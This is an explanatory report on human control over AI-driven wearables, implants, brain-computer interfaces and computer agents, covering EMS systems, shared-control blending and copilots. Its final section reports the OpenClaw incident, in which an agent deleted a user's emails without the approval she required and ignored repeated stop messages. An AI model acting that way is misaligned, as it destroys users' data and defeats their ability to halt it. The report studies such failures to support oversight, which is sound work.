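# Keeping People in Control of AI-Driven Wearables, Implants and Computers

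## What does it mean for an AI to act through a person's devices?

An AI system acts through a person's devices when its output makes a device do something without the person carrying out the last step. For example, the device might send current to a muscle, bend a knee with a motor, pump insulin, or send an email. A chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but here the output takes effect directly, so it matters a great deal whether the person wearing or using the device can prevent a wrong action, correct it, or stop it partway.

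Human Operator is a small and very literal example. Six people built it in 48 hours at MIT Hard Mode, an AI hardware hackathon that the MIT Media Lab hosted in March 2026. It won the "Learn" track in a field of roughly 40 teams (University of Waterloo, *Engineering student takes top prize at MIT's hardware-AI hackathon*, 2026).

In an example from one team member's project page, *Human Operator*, the wearer sits down at a piano and says "Hey Operator, play the melody". A head-mounted camera films what the wearer sees, and the software sends the video and the spoken request to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the cloud. Claude is used as a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It returns a sequence of motor commands, such as "press index finger" and "lift middle finger". A small server program on a local computer passes these to an Arduino, a cheap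 microcontroller, which opens and closes a set of relays (electrically operated switches). The relays route pulses from a stimulation unit to gel electrodes on the wearer's arm. Current passing through the skin makes the muscle under the live electrodes contract, which moves the finger down. This technique is called electrical muscle stimulation (EMS).

The wearer asked only for a melody, and the model determines which fingers move and in what order. The team's site, Human Operator's *We gave AI a body*, describes five steps from voice to stimulation, but none has the model check whether the finger landed on the right key. The team does mention a feedback loop, so perhaps the camera is also used for this check, but otherwise only the wearer can catch a wrong note.

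How well does it work? The public evidence is a set of demonstrations: Min (2026), in *What if AI could move your hand?*, lists a wave, some piano notes and an "OK" sign. He, Danry and colleagues, in *Human Operator*, their page of credits and press material, call it a prototype, neither a medical device nor a consumer product, and warn that EMS "can be dangerous if misused". Neither they nor anyone else appears to have published a safety evaluation, so there is no error rate, no count of wrong fingers and no record of pain or skin injury. The project establishes that a weekend is enough to connect a commercial model to a human hand. How often the connection misfires is unknown. (A University of Chicago system, which Ho, Nith and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Muscle Stimulation*, describe, also uses AI to generate its muscle instructions and comes from a laboratory with a much longer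 record in EMS.)

### The loop

The piano example shows a cycle that occurs in every device of this kind. The machine senses something, decides on an action and carries it out, and then somebody or something perceives the result. In *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) describe the person and the computer as each running a perception-action loop. The two loops meet wherever both can change the same thing, such as the position of a finger. In their account, an action fails when it is based on missing or misread information, which can happen in either loop. For example, the camera may miss the piano's edge, or the wearer may not realise that the machine caused the twitch in their wrist.

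Medical engineers have a narrower version of the same idea. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines a physiologic closed-loop controlled device as a system of sensors, control algorithms and actuators that automatically adjusts a variable in the body based on the sensors' measurements of the body. The agency's examples, as quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, include infusion systems, ventilators and stimulation systems.

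The devices fall into two families. Some sit on or in the body; others are things a person operates.

| Device | Senses | Decides | Actuates | How the person perceives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On or in the body* | | | | |
| Muscle stimulator with AI | Camera, microphone, sometimes motion sensors | Model picks a movement | Electrodes on the skin | Feels and sees the limb move |
| Powered exoskeleton | Joint angles, forces | Controller estimates the phase of the step | Motors at hip, knee or ankle | Feels the push |
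| Powered prosthesis | Muscle signals from the remaining limb | Controller picks a grip | Motors in the hand | Mostly by looking |
| Automated insulin pump | Glucose sensor under the skin | Dosing algorithm | Pump | A number on a screen, and later the body's response |
| Closed-loop neurostimulator | Electrical activity of brain or nerves | Detection algorithm | Implanted electrodes | Often only a change in symptoms |
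| *Operated by the person* | | | | |
| Computer or phone | Screenshots, files, messages | AI agent | Clicks, keystrokes, commands | The screen, if anyone is looking |
| Vehicle | Cameras, radar | Driving software | Steering, brakes, motor | Feels and sees the car move |

In the computer row, an AI agent is a program in which a model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools.

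The devices differ most in the right-hand column. A jerk of the arm is hard to miss, but too much insulin causes no sensation as it enters the body, and an agent working in a background window can delete an inbox before anybody looks. The device families also differ in what a mistake affects. With a device on the body, a mistake affects the wearer, possibly including the hand they would use to reach the off switch. A mistake at a computer leaves both hands free but damages files, money or messages, sometimes permanently.

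Most of these machines became automatic without language models. Insulin pumps and exoskeletons mainly run conventional control algorithms, and they have been in use long enough to have a record of injury reports and recalls. AI that moves the body has almost no such record, because the systems that pair a general-purpose model with muscle stimulation date from 2025 and 2026. Evidence from the older devices is therefore about automation on the body, and it applies to AI only where the mechanism is the same.

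### Operator, authority, override

In this report, the *operator* is the person who wears or uses the device through which the AI acts, even if a clinician or an employer chose its settings. The *actuator* is the part that turns a command into an effect, such as an electrode, a motor, a pump or a program that can delete files.

*Authority* is how far the AI's command, rather than the operator's, determines what the device does. It has little to do with force. An insulin pump's algorithm may have nearly full authority over the dose while the owner is asleep, even though the pump moves no limb. A wristband can buzz violently and still have no authority, because the wearer can choose not to move their arm.

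An *override* is any act by which the operator cancels, reverses or replaces the AI's command, such as grabbing the steering wheel, restoring a file or typing in a different dose. A *stop control* is an override that halts the AI's action altogether. Stopping can itself cause harm, so a device also needs a *safe state*, the condition it must reach after a stop to prevent that harm. For a muscle stimulator this is usually current off, though that is less clearly safe if the hand is holding a pan of hot oil. An exoskeleton that loses power in the middle of a step may drop its wearer, and a pump that stops delivering insulin is safe for a while and then dangerous. Medical regulation has a similar concept called "fallback mode". In the FDA's definition, as reproduced by RegDesk, a regulatory information company, a device enters this mode when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.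 The definition does not cover cases where the person notices a problem that the device has not detected.

### Approving, watching, acting jointly

A person can stay involved in an AI's actions in three ways. They can approve an action beforehand, as when an agent drafts an email and waits for a click. They can watch and interrupt, as a driver does with lane-keeping software. Or they and the machine can both contribute to the same movement at the same time, which engineers call *shared control*.

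Approval gives the person time to think, but they are approving a description of the action, which may omit whatever goes wrong. This matters little with text, because the user can reword the request if the output is bad. Mueller and colleagues call this pattern "prompt and repeat", and doubt that it is feasible in situations like driving, where the action is already under way. Watching the action avoids relying on a description, but the person has to notice an error and respond before the effect is complete.

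Research on robot arms has examples of both watching and joint action. *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors* (2026) concerns vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. It reviews an earlier system by Akinola and colleagues that uses a person's brain signals, recorded from the scalp, to detect the robot's wrong actions. The robot's control policy learns from those signals, so at least part of the benefit of the person's objection comes later. The paper's own model takes electromyography (EMG, a recording of electrical activity in muscles) as a direct input, so the person's muscle activity can shape the robot's commands as it moves. In these studies the arm is a separate machine. When a device stimulates the wearer's own arm, joint action may happen even if nobody designed for it, because the wearer's muscles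 still work and can pull against the stimulation. Mueller and colleagues observe that people who do not trust such a system may tense up and hinder it.

Their paper leans towards joint action. They argue that a computer will keep doing what a person intends only if that person takes part throughout. But this takes effort, and people often use these devices to save effort.

Human Operator does not fit neatly into any of the three roles. The spoken request is a kind of approval, but only for the melody. The team's project pages do not mention a stop control or a step where the wearer sees and accepts the planned finger sequence, though the prototype may have had them.

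### From suggestion to forced movement

A machine can have different degrees of authority over a person's actions. At the low end, it only makes suggestions, as when a voice says "turn left" or an email program offers a reply. A nudge goes a little further by making one option easier or more noticeable, for example with a light pull on the wrist or a box already ticked, but the person still decides. At the high end, the machine produces the movement itself. Mueller and colleagues describe this end as intervention that makes resistance "difficult or impossible in the moment".

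A single device can shift by itself along the range from warning a person to moving their body. *Adaptive Electrical Muscle Stimulation Improves Muscle Memory* (Choudhary, Nith and colleagues, 2025) describes a trainer for finger sequences that changes its method with the learner's mistakes. When errors are frequent, it moves the learner's fingers through the whole sequence. When they are moderate, it lifts the wrong finger and moves the right one. In its mildest mode it only warns the learner, but it does this by lifting the wrong finger, which is still a small forced movement. People therefore learn little from a label such as "advisory" unless they know what the actuator does.

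People can keep control while a device physically helps them. *FlexGuard* (2025), a design study of wearables for strength training, argues that trainees keep agency under physical guidance if they start the action, supply the effort, understand what the system is doing and can stop or override it. They lose some agency if the device unexpectedly finishes a lift for them, locks a joint or blocks a safe way out of a bad position. These are design guidelines, and whether people can stop a given device in time has to be measured.

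Force is thus only one thing to ask about. Mueller and colleagues propose four dimensions along which control between body and computer can shift, even from moment to moment:

- **Agency:** the degree to which the user has control of the body, or perceives that they have it.
- **Directness:** whether control is implicit or explicit.
- **Initiation:** who starts a change in control.
- **Transparency:** whether the control is visible or invisible to the user.

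An insulin pump that raises its dose overnight scores low on nearly all of these even when it is working as intended. Human Operator rates as explicit and started by the wearer, but only partly transparent, because the wearer knows that the machine will move a finger but may not know which one.

The first dimension combines having control with feeling in control, which a safety engineer would want to keep separate. The two can differ, and the paper itself notes that a computer may control a body without the user being aware of it. The feeling is also hard to measure. The computer scientist Jarrod Knibbe called the question "do you feel in control?" broadly unanswerable and the data it yields almost arbitrary. His talk is included in *Designing Computers’ Control Over Our Bodies*, the report by Bianchi-Berthouze, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues on the seminar behind the paper.

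That seminar met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany from 2 to 7 June 2024. Its 24 participants listed 118 problems and grouped them into ten. After further revision, the paper published in April 2026 had 25 authors and listed thirteen challenges under the headings of technology, design, ethics and users. The paper presents organised expert opinion. The organisers invited people they knew or could find online, and the authors concede that they could have included more participants with a less "positive mindset". The dimensions make a usable vocabulary, but nobody has yet shown that they predict which devices people can control.

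### Why people hand over control

The paper sorts the motives for using such systems, collected at the seminar, into six groups. People may want an ability they lack, as with an EMS system that guides the hand of someone who knows no aerodynamics to draw the airflow around a model car. They may want to exceed human limits, as when stimulation makes a finger press a camera shutter faster than the person could react. They may want to regain an ability lost to illness or injury. They may want to save effort by letting the machine control one hand while they attend to something else. Some want a device to *remove* an ability, such as by holding a worker's hand back from a hazard or helping someone resist a compulsion. Others do it for fun, much as people ride roller coasters.

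Mueller and colleagues distinguish performing a skill from learning it, and warn that better performance under a device's control may leave no lasting learning. Human Operator's site, by contrast, advertises "Learn anything, instantly". Choudhary and colleagues claim that their adaptive trainer improved muscle memory, so lasting learning may depend on how much the device leaves for the learner to do.

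The motives also call for different kinds of override. When stimulation acts faster than a person can react, they can't veto a movement as it happens, so any control they have must come earlier. Someone who lets a device move their hand so that they can think about something else is poorly placed to monitor it. In rehabilitation, the machine should have less control over the weeks as the patient recovers. A person who asks a device to hold them back from a compulsive act may want the override to be hard to reach just when they most want to use it. But a device with that property would also suit an employer or a prison, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse such systems to control people.

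## How does a model's output become a body movement, and where do errors enter?

A muscle normally contracts when a nerve carries an impulse to it. EMS uses short pulses of current instead, so the muscle tightens whether or not the wearer meant to move. The software can change the strength, length and frequency of the pulses and when they stop, but it can't set an angle or force directly. A command such as "bend the wrist by 20 degrees" therefore has to be converted into pulse settings, and the same settings move different people by different amounts.

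### Why the force and aim are crude

The force of a stimulated contraction builds up fast. *Modeling Perceived Force of Electrical Muscle Stimulation to Improve User's Recall* (Guruvugari, Nith and Lopes, 2026) quotes Kruijff and colleagues, who built an early interactive EMS system and found the contraction "hard to control". Stimulation is also hard to aim. Tamaki and colleagues' PossessedHand, a 2011 system that moves the user's hand, could control five of 16 joints independently, but the other 11 made unwanted movements. Current spreads through tissue, and the muscles that move the fingers lie close together. Ho and colleagues point out that deeper muscles are hard to reach from the skin.

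Researchers have since improved both. Electrodes on the back of the hand can move individual fingers more independently, and feedback helps control force and position. In the experiment by Guruvugari and colleagues, the participant gripped a handle containing a force sensor, and a controller adjusted the pulse length between 20 and 720 millionths of a second until the measured force matched the target. This method depends on the sensor, and a person opening a jar at home has none between hand and lid. A camera can show the grip but not its force. Pedro Lopes, who leads the Chicago laboratory, said in a University of Chicago article that the models would need to "feel what users feel".

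Calibration partly compensates for this. The experimenter moves the electrodes until the current produces the intended movement without causing pain or moving other joints, then finds the strongest stimulation the person is comfortable with. Guruvugari and colleagues did this for 12 people, and the strongest comfortable grip averaged about 4.3 kg, with a standard deviation of 1.5 kg. A setting copied from one person to another could easily be too weak or unpleasantly strong.

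People are also poor at reproducing a force they have just felt. In the same experiment, the stimulator closed the participant's hand, and a few seconds later the participant tried to squeeze equally hard unaided. They overshot by a median of 19%. The median overshoot was 80% at the lowest force, 500 grams, and 4% at each person's maximum. In a quarter of all trials, participants squeezed more than twice as hard as they had under stimulation. The experiment doesn't show whether they misjudged the force they felt or failed to produce the force they intended. In either case, a wearer who tries to repeat a gentle machine-driven movement may apply far too much force. A model fitted to each person's errors improved median recall by about 35%.

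### From a spoken request to a pulse

Ho and colleagues use a language model to direct this hardware. Their system works in stages, so an error can be traced to the stage where it began. They note that a single end-to-end model could do the same work, though it would be harder to inspect. In one of their examples, a traveller in Germany can't open a tilt-turn window, which swings open from the side or tilts open from the top depending on where the handle points.

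A user says, "EMS, help me open this window for ventilation." Smart glasses record her voice and take a photo of what she sees, and the system adds her location. A suit with motion sensors measures how she is standing and where her arms are.

The first call to the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, produces a short plain-language tutorial on how to open that window. Every later step depends on this text, and small gaps in the input can change it completely. When the researchers cropped a photo to show a can of cooking spray but not the frying pan, the model produced an instruction to shake the can, as if it held spray paint. In another test, a photo of bicycle handlebars with the vague request "EMS help me" led to instructions to brake, when the cyclist wanted to get a shoe out of a pedal.

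Language models also tend to assume that people are right-handed, so the system uses a hand tracker and an object detector instead of GPT-4.1 to work out which hand holds what. It then adds their results to the prompt.

A second call turns the tutorial into body movements. The model needs the wearer's pose for this, which another program converts into phrases such as "palm up". Without the pose, the generated instructions for the window never brought the user's hands towards the handle. A third call then matches each movement to an entry in a knowledge base, which lists the movements the electrodes can produce and the stimulation settings for each. If a step needs the left hand but that hand has no electrodes, the system either skips the step and reads it aloud or stops, depending on what the user chose.

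The next stage uses fixed rules, not a language model, to check each command against a table of how far each human joint can turn, a list of which joint connects to which, and the wearer's current pose. The rules block commands that no body could carry out, such as turning the neck by 180 degrees, and commands that the wearer can't carry out from their current pose, such as turning the neck another 10 degrees when it is already at its limit. Where a joint closer to the torso could help, the rules are meant to divide the movement between joints.

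Once the wearer has confirmed, the stimulator delivers the pulses and motion sensors track the joint. The sequence continues if the joint moves in the expected direction, and the current stops if it barely moves for three seconds. After each movement instruction, the glasses take another photo, which the language model uses to select the next step. The model can skip a step that has already happened or repeat one up to five times.

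The photo check can detect a failure without identifying its cause. In the paper's example of a child-proof pill bottle, the first plan was to squeeze the cap and turn it. When the cap stayed on, the system repeated the turn, but this bottle needed a push, so repeating the same gesture could not open it. The user had to say that it hadn't worked and ask for something different.

### Two turns of the wrist

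The pill bottle also shows the joint rules at work. Suppose the plan calls for a 45-degree turn and the wrist can only manage another 14 degrees before reaching its limit. The rules give the wrist those 14 degrees and pass the remainder up the arm:

45 − 14 = 31 degrees at the elbow

If the elbow had also reached the limit of its range, the system would have assigned the remainder to the shoulder. If no joint could have made up the remainder, the system would have abandoned the movement.

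This sum works only if both joints turn the hand about the same axis, which is left unstated. Bending the elbow by 31 degrees would raise the hand without turning the cap, so the movement would be wrong even though the arithmetic was right. The 31 degrees presumably refers to a twist of the forearm.

The window handle is a clearer example. Tilting the window open requires a half turn of the handle, from six o'clock to twelve o'clock. The language model correctly identified this but then generated an instruction to rotate the wrist by 180 degrees, which nobody can do. With the joint rules in place, the system spread the turn over the wrist, elbow and shoulder. When Ho and colleagues removed the rules, the impossible instruction went through unchanged. They did this only on paper. On a person, the muscle would presumably have kept pulling at the end of the joint's range until the three-second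 check cut the current.

A model can identify a window correctly and still output a movement that a person's arm can't make. The joint rules fix this error by checking the movement against a table of joint angles, but they can't detect when the model has mistaken one kind of window for another.

### What the ablation study measured

An ablation study removes one part of a system at a time to see how much worse the output gets. For theirs, Ho and colleagues chose 12 physical tasks, including spraying paint, opening a pill bottle, cutting vegetables and using a mitre saw. Three of the researchers, with 23 years of combined experience in electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), wrote the shortest sequence of stimulation commands they thought would convey each task and tested the commands on their own bodies. This took about 20 hours. Some tasks needed one gesture and others needed 17.

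They then generated one sequence per task from each of five versions: the full system, three versions with a part missing, and plain GPT-4.1. Even the plain model received the list of valid movements and the required format, because otherwise its output could not have been compared with the others.

The score is an edit distance, the total penalty for the changes needed to turn the generated sequence into the expert one. An extra instruction adds 1 and a missing one adds 6. For an instruction that partly matches, the wrong side of the body adds 2, the wrong joint adds 2, and the wrong kind of movement at the right joint (such as bending instead of straightening) adds 1. Exceeding a joint's limit and breaking the format each add 2. An algorithm aligns the two sequences to make the total as low as possible. For example, if the system moves the left wrist instead of the right and omits one later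 step, it scores 2 + 6 = 8.

| Version | All 12 tasks | Tasks that depend on context | Tasks that depend on pose | Tasks that depend on body limits | All tasks, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 6.8 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 10 |
| No pose information | 24.6 | 11.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 11 |
| No context | 28.4 | 23.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 12 |
| No joint limits or user preferences | 30.8 | 11.0 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 13 |
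| Plain GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 25.3 | 49.8 | 61.8 | 19 |

*Mean distance from the expert instructions. Lower is better.*

The reduced versions' failures fit the information each one lacked. Without context, the system skipped winding on a disposable camera's film and went straight to pressing the shutter. Without pose information, it treated both hands as already on a golf club, although the photo showed otherwise, and produced no instruction.

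The paper reports roughly three times fewer errors, based on weighted scores of 45.6 and 15.4. Without the weights, the scores are 19 and 10, a bit under a twofold difference. The case for the individual modules depends even more on the weights. Leaving out pose information raises the weighted score by more than half but the unweighted score only from 10 to 11. On the four tasks meant to depend on pose, the version without it needed fewer unweighted edits than the full system (9 against 11). The result is still fair if a missing step is six times as bad as an extra one, but the researchers chose that ratio themselves. They also generated only one sequence per version and task, and a language model may answer differently the next time.

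The full system was also far from expert quality. The expert sequences averaged just under eight gestures, so an unweighted distance of 10 means more edits than the average sequence had steps. The paper acknowledges that the system never matched the experts perfectly. Some of the difference may be harmless, because a body can reach the same result in more than one way and an unusual movement that works still worsens the score.

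The distance score does not measure the risk of injury, and its weights are arguably backwards for that purpose. An extra movement gets the smallest penalty because it may only embellish a gesture, but someone holding a kitchen knife would much rather the machine skip a step than add a jerk of the wrist. Moving the wrong hand is penalized only a third as much as doing nothing. The score also ignores force, speed, and whatever the hand is holding. The study switched off the checks that run during a movement, and it compared lists of commands without running them on anybody else. A lower distance is evidence of better instructions, and perhaps indirectly of fewer dangerous ones, but two sequences with the same score could affect a person in completely different ways.

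The extra modules also add delay. The full system took 23.6 seconds on average to generate its instructions, compared with 7.2 for the plain model, mainly because the full system calls the language model three times rather than once. That is long enough for a person to move the bottle to the other hand. The paper's examples are limited to tasks where the delay wouldn't matter, and newer models may well be faster and more accurate than GPT-4.1. But even a faster system is risky if the scene can change between the photo and the stimulation.

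### Five ways to get a movement wrong

In a later experiment, Ho and colleagues deliberately gave people wrong movements, which they sorted into five classes. Most resemble errors from the ablation study, and some imitate tracking faults.

| Error | Example | Where it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Misread mechanism | The system treats a child-proof bottle as an ordinary one and never pushes the cap | Tutorial text |
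| Wrong order | It pulls the release lever of a magnetic sweeper before the sweeper has picked up any nails | Movement instructions |
| Meaningless movement | It adds elbow movements that have nothing to do with taking a photo | Movement or stimulation instructions |
| Wrong joint | It turns the neck when the hand should turn the avocado cutter | Instruction generation or body tracking |
| Wrong hand | It shakes the left hand while the spray can is in the right | Instruction generation or hand tracking |

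The joint rules do little about any of these mistakes. A neck can turn and an empty left hand can shake, so the rules allow every example in the table if the angle is within range. The motion sensors wouldn't detect a problem either, because the joint goes exactly where the command sends it. The photo check might show that the can hasn't sprayed or that the nails are still on the floor, but it happens only after the movement and uses the same language model that may have caused the mistake.

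Limits on what a device can do are useful for preventing impossible or extreme actions, but they still allow ordinary actions that are wrong. An unwanted 20-degree turn of the neck matters little on a sofa but could be serious on a bicycle in traffic, and a table of joint limits doesn't account for the person's surroundings.

The five classes also cover only errors in the plan. A correct plan can still produce the wrong movement, for the reasons that made PossessedHand imprecise. An electrode may have slipped, the current may reach a neighbouring muscle, or the grip may be stronger than the task needs. The stimulation can also produce too little force. Participants often had to finish opening the pill bottle with their own strength. Ho and colleagues calibrated the stimulation for each participant before the experiment, so the study provides little evidence about how the suit would work if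 somebody put it on in a hurry. Lopes told the University of Chicago that the system is a "superhero suit" for the lab and not yet ready for everyday wear.

### When the person and the AI both steer

With electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), shared control can arise because the wearer's muscles can resist, but many prostheses, exoskeletons and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) combine the person's and the AI's commands deliberately. A BCI records brain activity and translates it into commands for a device. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes shared control in BCIs as merging the decoded brain signal with information from sensors in the surroundings. It ranges from systems where the sensors only inform the user to ones where the device is semi-autonomous.

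The simplest way to combine two commands is a weighted average:

**u = (1 − a) × human + a × AI**

Here u is the command that reaches the actuator and a is the AI's authority, a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 their command has no effect. Engineers call this policy blending. *NI-ACT* (2026), a paper on using brain signals to handle objects, cites Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 formal treatment of it, along with work that blended brain signals with vision-guided robotics to help a neuroprosthetic arm grasp things.

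Blending is useful when the AI's command matches the movement the person intends. Suppose a = 0.7 and the person is trying to turn an artificial wrist by 20 degrees, but their muscle signal is noisy and comes out as 15. If the AI has recognised the cup they are reaching for and commands 20, the wrist turns by 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 20 = 18.5 degrees, which reduces the error from 5 degrees to 1.5.

Now suppose they disagree. The person commands −10 degrees, away from the cup, perhaps because they've noticed that it is too hot. The AI still commands +20:

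u = 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 20 = −3 + 14 = **+11 degrees**

The limb moves towards the cup, against the person's will. Their command reduces the movement, which would otherwise have been 14 degrees, but doesn't reverse it. To hold the wrist still, they would have to command about −47 degrees, nearly five times what they asked for, and the device may not accept a command that large.

With these two commands, the direction flips at a = 1/3. At a = 0.3 the wrist moves by −1 degree, still in the direction the person wanted. When the commands oppose each other, the person determines the direction only while a is smaller than the size of their command divided by the combined size of both commands. A small correction against a large AI command can therefore be overridden even at a low a. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, lists "human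 as the leader in human-AI teams" among its principles. No fixed value of a above zero guarantees that the person leads, although software could lower a whenever the two commands point in opposite directions.

A device that always yielded to the user's opposing commands would sometimes act on noise, because it can't easily tell noise from disagreement. A command of −10 might mean "stop, it's hot", or it might come from a twitch or a badly decoded brain signal. The noisier the signal, the stronger the argument for giving the AI more authority. People with severe paralysis often have only noisy signals, so the people least able to pull back physically may get the devices that overrule them most.

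The formula describes a prosthesis best. The software reads the person's muscle signals, calculates u and drives the motors, and the wearer has no other way to move that hand. In an exoskeleton, the person's leg is inside the machine, so part of the blending happens through forces at the joint. Whatever value the software gives a, the wearer can push back as far as their strength allows, but a motor can also push against a good step. Patrick Slade, a bioengineer at Harvard, says in Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026) that motors sometimes make movement harder because the device is out of harmony with the person.

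Slade's group uses machine learning to estimate things like walking speed and the difference between a stroke patient's two legs, and uses these estimates to adjust when the robot helps and how strongly. An error can be in timing alone, as when the robot pushes with the right force and in the right direction but too early. Slade notes that the training data may also lack activities such as climbing stairs, turning round and walking on uneven ground. Someone also has to choose the device's goal, which could be less effort, faster walking, a more even gait or less load on a painful knee. A device that helps a person with a painful knee walk faster may not be doing what that person would have chosen.

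### AI copilots for brain-computer interfaces

Some systems skip blending and divide the task by time, so the person starts each step and the machine carries it out. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* (2018) tested this with a drinking task. Seven able-bodied men used brain signals recorded from the scalp (EEG) or eye movements (EOG) to start reaching, grasping, drinking, moving back and releasing the cup, and a vision-guided exoskeleton then moved the arm. Starting a step took 2.1 seconds on average. Three-quarters of the attempts had succeeded by 1.9 seconds with eye movements and by 4.1 seconds with EEG. That is quick enough for drinking, but if the person had to interrupt a step through EEG, four seconds could be longer than the step itself.

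*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* observed in 2020 that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control, but users preferred more control.

More recent systems keep the person involved throughout the movement. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an "AI copilot" for a BCI that needs no surgery, developed by a team led by Jonathan Kao at the University of California, Los Angeles. Participants wore an EEG cap, and a decoder translated their brain activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI used a camera to track these movements, inferred what the person was trying to do and helped them do it. The four participants, one of them paralysed from the waist down, moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second,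 and used the arm to move four blocks to marked positions.

All participants were significantly faster with the copilot. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, the rate of hitting targets rose 2.1-fold for the participants without paralysis and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant. He couldn't complete the arm task without the copilot, but with it he succeeded 93% of the time and, according to UCLA, took about six and a half minutes.

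The participant could move the blocks only with the copilot's help, and cases like his are the best argument for copilots. They are also the cases where it's hardest to tell who did what, because the success rate doesn't measure how much of the path came from his brain signals. The review names unknown targets and changing surroundings as topics for future research, which suggests that the copilot had a fairly short list of things he might want. A copilot that guesses well needs very little input to choose from a short list. Outside the lab the list is longer, and sometimes the person wants something that isn't on it.

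More autonomy has other benefits. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a 2026 study by Douglas and colleagues, tested several users and several robots under arrangements ranging from direct brain control to only specifying a goal. According to the editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, the study found that increasing autonomy significantly reduced users' workload while preserving accuracy and efficiency. A lower workload matters for anyone who has to use such a device all day. But accuracy and workload don't measure whether the robot did what the user wanted for the reason the user wanted it.

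*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for an error that can arise when such a system also adapts over time. The assistance adjusts itself to short-term signs of success, such as smooth movement or low effort, while something the user cares about more gets worse. Suppose the software slightly raises *a* in the blending formula after every successful grasp. At first *a* is 0.3, and a determined correction by the user still decides the direction. Some weeks later *a* is 0.7 and the success rate has gone up, but the same correction no longer decides the direction. No single update looks like an error. The definition excludes a device whose *a* was too high from the start, which Nagarajan calls over-assistance.

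The proposed remedy is a gate that adjusts how much the AI helps from moment to moment, based on how clear the brain signal is, how uncertain the decoding is, how serious a mistake would be, how tired the user is and what goals the user or their clinician has set. When the signal is clear and little is at stake, the AI helps at full speed. When the signal is doubtful, the gate restricts the AI to a narrower set of actions or has it offer alternatives. When a mistake would be serious, the AI asks first or returns control. Nobody has tested this gate yet, and it relies on estimates of uncertainty and stakes that could be wrong. If a copilot assigned high confidence to a wrong guess about a cup, the gate would treat the case as clear.

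Nagarajan also suggests how to find out what a copilot contributes. Researchers would feed the same decoded brain signals to several versions of the assistance, so that any difference in the results must come from the assistance and not from better decoding. They would then reduce the AI's help step by step and record both the task score and how much control users feel they have. With the UCLA system, this experiment could show at what level of assistance the paralysed participant's own commands stop affecting where the block ends up.

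## What has gone wrong when AI agents operated people's computers?

A person using an AI agent on a computer usually describes a task and leaves the agent to carry it out, rather than sharing control of each movement as with a prosthesis. The agent runs commands with whatever permissions the person's account gives it, often faster than anyone could read them. In 2026, several people publicly described how an agent had deleted things they wanted to keep.

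Most of these accounts rest on one user's post, sometimes with screenshots, and the press coverage largely repeats the post. Several also include the agent's own explanation. When a user asks a language model why it did something, it writes a plausible answer from the text it has, which may include a log of its commands, but it has no separate record of what caused its choice. Its answer can therefore describe the events correctly, but it isn't evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

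### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she posted on X about using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained the executive's trust before she gave it her real inbox. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old mail in other accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted her account on his blog, including her request that the agent check this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete,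 but "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began trashing and archiving hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. Her screenshots show its commands, with comments such as "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" (with an exception for a list of mail to keep) and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She finally stopped it by running to the Mac mini and killing all the processes. Email services usually keep trashed mail for a while, so she could probably recover at least some of it.

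Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and this has to hold the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and whatever it has read. When the window fills up, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version. Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and that the agent "lost my original instruction" as a result. If the shorter version kept the instruction to clear old mail but dropped the instruction to wait, deleting the mail would have looked to the model like the next step of the job.

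This would also explain why weeks of testing did not reveal the problem. A small inbox may never fill the window, so Yue could have repeated the same test for months without seeing the fault.

This is still her own diagnosis, and she was unsure about part of it. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's instruction files. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she might have missed something, and that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet". Afterwards the agent wrote that it had violated her instruction. That could mean the instruction had survived compaction, or that the model was agreeing with an upset user.

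PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of this was real. The incident registers do little to settle the question, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) rests on one press report and the text of the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is AI-generated. Better evidence for her story is that OpenClaw's developers quickly changed their software in a way that closely fits it.

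### Why the stop messages had no effect

Compaction doesn't explain why three orders to stop failed. They were new messages, and she sent them while the deletion was under way.

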